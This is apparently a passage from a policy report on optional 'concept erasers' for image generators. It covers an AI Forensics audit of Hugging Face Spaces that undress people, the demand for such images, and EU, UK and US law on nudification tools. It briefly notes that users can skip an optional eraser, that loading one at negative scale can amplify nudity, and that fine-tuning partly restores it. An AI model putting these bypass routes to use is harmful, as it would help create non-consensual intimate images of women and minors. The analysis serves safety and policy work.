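They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, then used a language model to review the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign that the author had added a check on the output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that visitors submitted. Most of the output checks used Stable Diffusion's old safety classifier, which anyone can add for free.

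This is probably the best available evidence of how often people adopt an optional safeguard. However, the language model may have misread some of the code, and the count would miss any checks that Hugging Face runs outside a Space's code. Some of the apps may also have had little need for a filter. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most authors would still have left out the free classifier.

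Bouchaud and Semenzin then tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one simple request to undress her, without trying to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine produced a fake nude. Someone without technical skill could therefore get such a picture from most of these models, though a test with one prompt and one picture per model can't show how often each would comply.

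To find out what visitors ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions, which another AI model sorted into categories.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests |
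| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests |

About 61% of all requests sought to sexualise the person in an uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of those people, and 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were real and how many were AI-generated.

The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content, but that claim is too strong. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that identified visitors, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. Someone who kept getting an error might have reworded the same request many times, and each version would count separately. The figures show real demand for sexual images, but not what share of Hugging Face's users want them.

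AI Forensics gave Hugging Face the findings before publication so that it could act on them and the report could include some of the company's feedback. AI Forensics also says it does not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the pictures.

Authorities in France and the United States took up the findings within days. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online content. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hugging Face was asked what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children.

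A platform could test apps as well as write a policy. An August update to the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The organisation ran it and found Spaces that could. A platform could run such a test before publishing each app and require developers to fix any that failed, perhaps by attaching an eraser. The platform would then be checking what each app can produce instead of relying on developers to choose a safeguard.

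Even a strict platform can enforce its rules only on its own site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai banned models that recreate real people's likenesses, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### Who has a legal duty

Imitating Van Gogh's style is lawful, so no law requires anyone to load a Van Gogh eraser. Several recent laws cover generators of intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and different laws place duties on different people.

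| Rule | Who has the duty | Could an optional eraser count as compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain AI systems | Developers who supply the system, and deployers who use it to make such material | Probably not on its own |
| England and Wales: intimate-image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies one, and hosts once they know about it | Weak evidence for a defence |
| UK: child-abuse image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or possesses one, and hosts once they know about it | No |
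| England and Wales: creating or requesting intimate images | The user | No, because the offence concerns the picture |
| Minnesota: nudification tools | Whoever owns or controls the tool | No, though an enforced eraser could help prevent violations |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that receive removal requests | No, because the duties concern published pictures |

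Courts have had little time to interpret most of these rules, so the last column is a reading of the texts and not settled law.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, as confirmed in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal did not include them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

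The AI Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider. A provider breaks the law if it designed the system to make the banned material. It also breaks the law if both of the following are true:

1. The system makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification".
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse.

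The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, filters and usage restrictions. Erasers aren't on the list, but the list only gives examples. An adequate safeguard has to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The provider also has to consider how users could foreseeably get around the safeguard without significantly modifying the system.

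A separate nudity eraser does badly on this test. A user who doesn't load it has modified nothing and is running the base model as the provider released it. If that model readily produces the banned material and has no other safeguards, the provider could hardly rely on an eraser that users are free not to load.

An eraser that a hosted service attaches to every request fits the law much better, provided that it works well enough and the provider responds to reports of misuse. The provider would need test results to show that the eraser works well enough, because one with a high leak rate might not be adequate even if customers can't detach it.

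A merged eraser is harder to judge. If the provider keeps the base model private, users have to alter the weights to restore the concept. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary cartoon pictures partly brought nudity back. People often fine-tune image models, so a regulator could call this foreseeable, while a provider could reply that retraining a model is a significant technical modification, a phrase the regulation doesn't define. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices don't cover the new bans.

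Providers of open weights might also argue that the bans don't apply to them because a bare file of weights is not an AI *system*. The bans cover systems, and the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI *models*. But the introductory text on how providers should correct misuse mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the bans to reach at least some downloadable generators.

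Deployers, the people and organisations that use a system, break the rule only if they use the system with the aim of making the banned material. Leaving out an eraser is therefore not an offence in itself. A studio that runs a model without one to make lawful pictures does not break the rule, even if a banned picture appears by accident.

The rule may not cover home users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law can still apply to them. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them publicly.

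The bans don't separately prohibit hosting, so it may matter a great deal whether a platform such as Hugging Face counts as a provider of the Spaces on its site or only as their host. Enforcement has barely begun. On December 3, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

### The United Kingdom

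In England and Wales, Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images. The section came into force on June 29, 2026, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", which can include an adapter file.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone made or supplied the thing for use as such a generator. An app that advertises undressing clearly meets this test. A general-purpose image model might not, especially if its developer has made an effort to prevent such use.

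The same test should protect people who publish nudity erasers in good faith. Loading an eraser at a negative scale might strengthen the concept, but a reasonable person would see a file made and labelled to suppress nudity as a safeguard. The test would probably not protect someone who promoted the same file as a way to produce intimate images of real people.

A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to make intimate images without consent. An optional eraser would be weak evidence of this, because a prosecutor could ask why the developer didn't merge the eraser, filter the training pictures or keep the model on a hosted service. The developer might answer that merging achieves little when the base model is already public. That could be a good answer for someone who adapts another company's model, but not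 for the company that chose to release it. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence but isn't binding law.

The rule for child-abuse image generators is stricter. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating such images. In August 2026, the official text still listed the section as not yet in force. The section has no defence for people who took reasonable steps, but a person who possessed or supplied a generator can argue that they didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. Publishing an eraser beside such a generator would not help the developer, and might suggest that they knew what the generator could do.

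Under both sections, a platform that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. The sections therefore don't require a host to check in advance whether an uploaded model comes with an eraser.

According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a law firm's summary, it is now an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of someone without their consent. A user who makes such an image is guilty whether or not an eraser was loaded. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, say that the government intends to extend platforms' responsibilities by making these priority offences under the Online Safety Act, the law that regulates online platforms.

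### The United States

Minnesota has the broadest of the American laws described here. The legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software. Since August 1, 2026, it has barred them from letting users access, download or use that software to make a realistic picture that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original did not. A person shown in such a picture can sue for up to three times their actual losses, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

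The law contains no defence for people who used reasonable safeguards. An enforced eraser helps only by preventing the pictures, and each one that gets through might count as a violation. If 20 of 1,000 attempts by a hosted service's customers succeeded, the service could face $10 million in penalties. A service with an eraser would therefore also want to check finished pictures and block customers who kept trying.

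The law exempts software that requires "technical skill" to make such pictures, defined as substantial, individual skill and judgment in shaping the output. Leaving out an eraser takes no skill of that kind. Installing a model at home takes some technical knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't shape the picture. The exemption would fit a traditional photo editor better than a model that needs only a short prompt.

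The law is less clear about a developer who publishes a base model and an optional eraser. The ban on letting users download software for this purpose seems to cover open weights. But the developer might argue that it doesn't control copies on other people's computers, or that it offered the model for other purposes.

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state and that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*. The ruling leaves the law in effect but doesn't settle whether it is valid.

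MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California also have laws aimed at operators of nudification services. Florida and Utah require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request.

US federal law mainly regulates the images themselves. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Federal law also bans producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. Neither law requires developers to attach a concept eraser to a model.

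### The case for optional modules

The new laws support Lyu and colleagues' argument that removable erasers help businesses follow different rules in different places. The EU ban permits realistic intimate images of people who have given explicit consent, and its introductory text mentions medical simulations as a lawful use. Minnesota's law has no exception for consent. A company that makes medical simulations from patients' photographs could leave its nudity eraser off for consenting patients in the EU and attach it to every request from Minnesota. If the eraser were permanently merged, the company would have to maintain two models or stop serving those EU patients.

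Permanent erasure can also block lawful work. The EU ban doesn't cover nudes that depict no identifiable person, or artistic nudes that are not realistic. Bouchaud and Semenzin likewise say they don't object to legitimate, consensual AI-generated sexual content. A general nudity eraser can't distinguish a life-drawing exercise from a fake picture of a classmate, because the difference is who appears in the picture and whether they agreed. If the eraser is removable, the user can make that judgment.

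Many people can offer only optional safety modules. A hobbyist who trains an eraser for a public model can't withdraw the base model from the internet, so others can still use it without the eraser. If law or custom treated optional erasers as worthless, some hobbyists might stop publishing them, and users who want them would lose a useful tool.

### The case against them

The people most at risk from intimate-image generators usually neither use nor deploy them. A woman whose former classmate uploads her photograph gets no protection from an eraser that the classmate can leave out, even if the eraser performs well in tests.

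She isn't much better off when a deployer who doesn't care makes the choice. Almost no developers of Spaces added a free classifier to their apps, though they could have. A safeguard slows the app down and may turn visitors away, while most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for regulation.

An optional eraser can also let a developer appear to have dealt with a problem. A company could release a model that readily produces fake nudes, publish an effective eraser beside it and advertise the eraser's test results. Those results might be accurate, but they would not apply when people run the model without the eraser.

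The arguments for optional modules mostly concern deployers who want to act lawfully, while the arguments against concern people who don't. A sensible rule can therefore treat deployers and their users differently. A hosted service could choose erasers to suit local law and lawful uses, as long as it is responsible for the result and its users can't switch them off. The EU ban works roughly this way, since it lets the provider choose the safeguard but requires it to work.

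When users run open weights themselves, no separate operator can keep the eraser on. An optional eraser may still be a reasonable compromise for a painting style, but a provider that wants to protect real people from having intimate images made of them has to make the released weights themselves less capable of producing such images, or not release them.

### What an honest safety claim should state

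If a developer announces that an eraser removes Van Gogh's style from 98% of pictures, that figure applies only when someone loads the eraser at the right scale. Readers also need to know who decides whether to load it, and what the model does when the eraser is off or reversed.

| What to state | Hosted service that keeps its eraser private | Eraser that people download |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls loading | The provider, for every request | The user, so it doesn't stop anyone who leaves it out |
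| Results with the eraser on | How often the concept still appears, including under attack | The same, for a stated base model and scale |
| Results with the eraser off | The base model's rate, in case the eraser fails to load | The base model's rate, which unwilling users will get |
| Results with the eraser reversed | Needed if customers can set its scale or upload adapters | The rate at a scale of −1, including for prompts that don't request the concept |

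The results with the eraser on should cover prompts that name the concept, prompts that only describe it, and attacks designed to bring it back. If the eraser has a gate, the developer should report results with and without the gate, because some home interfaces ignore it. If the developer merged the eraser, they should state whether the original base model is public and how much of the concept returns after ordinary fine-tuning.

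Published results for Van Gogh erasers only partly cover what happens when the eraser is on, off or reversed. Lyu and colleagues reported scores with their eraser on and off but not reversed, and p1atdev showed all three conditions, but only in sample pictures.

Developers should take more care when reporting the result of reversing a nudity eraser, because readers can learn from it how well the file would work as an amplifier. A developer can publish the rate without sample pictures. The developer should also run the test before release, and may decide to keep the file on a hosted service if reversing it greatly increases nudity for ordinary prompts.

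How well an eraser protects other people also depends on how many copies of the model run with it. Suppose an eraser cuts the rate of an unwanted concept from 90% to 5%, but only 3% of apps load it, the same share of Spaces that had an output check. If every app made the same number of pictures from the same prompts, the average rate would still be about 87%. The developer could not truthfully claim that the eraser protects the people who might appear in those pictures, even though it works in the apps that load it.
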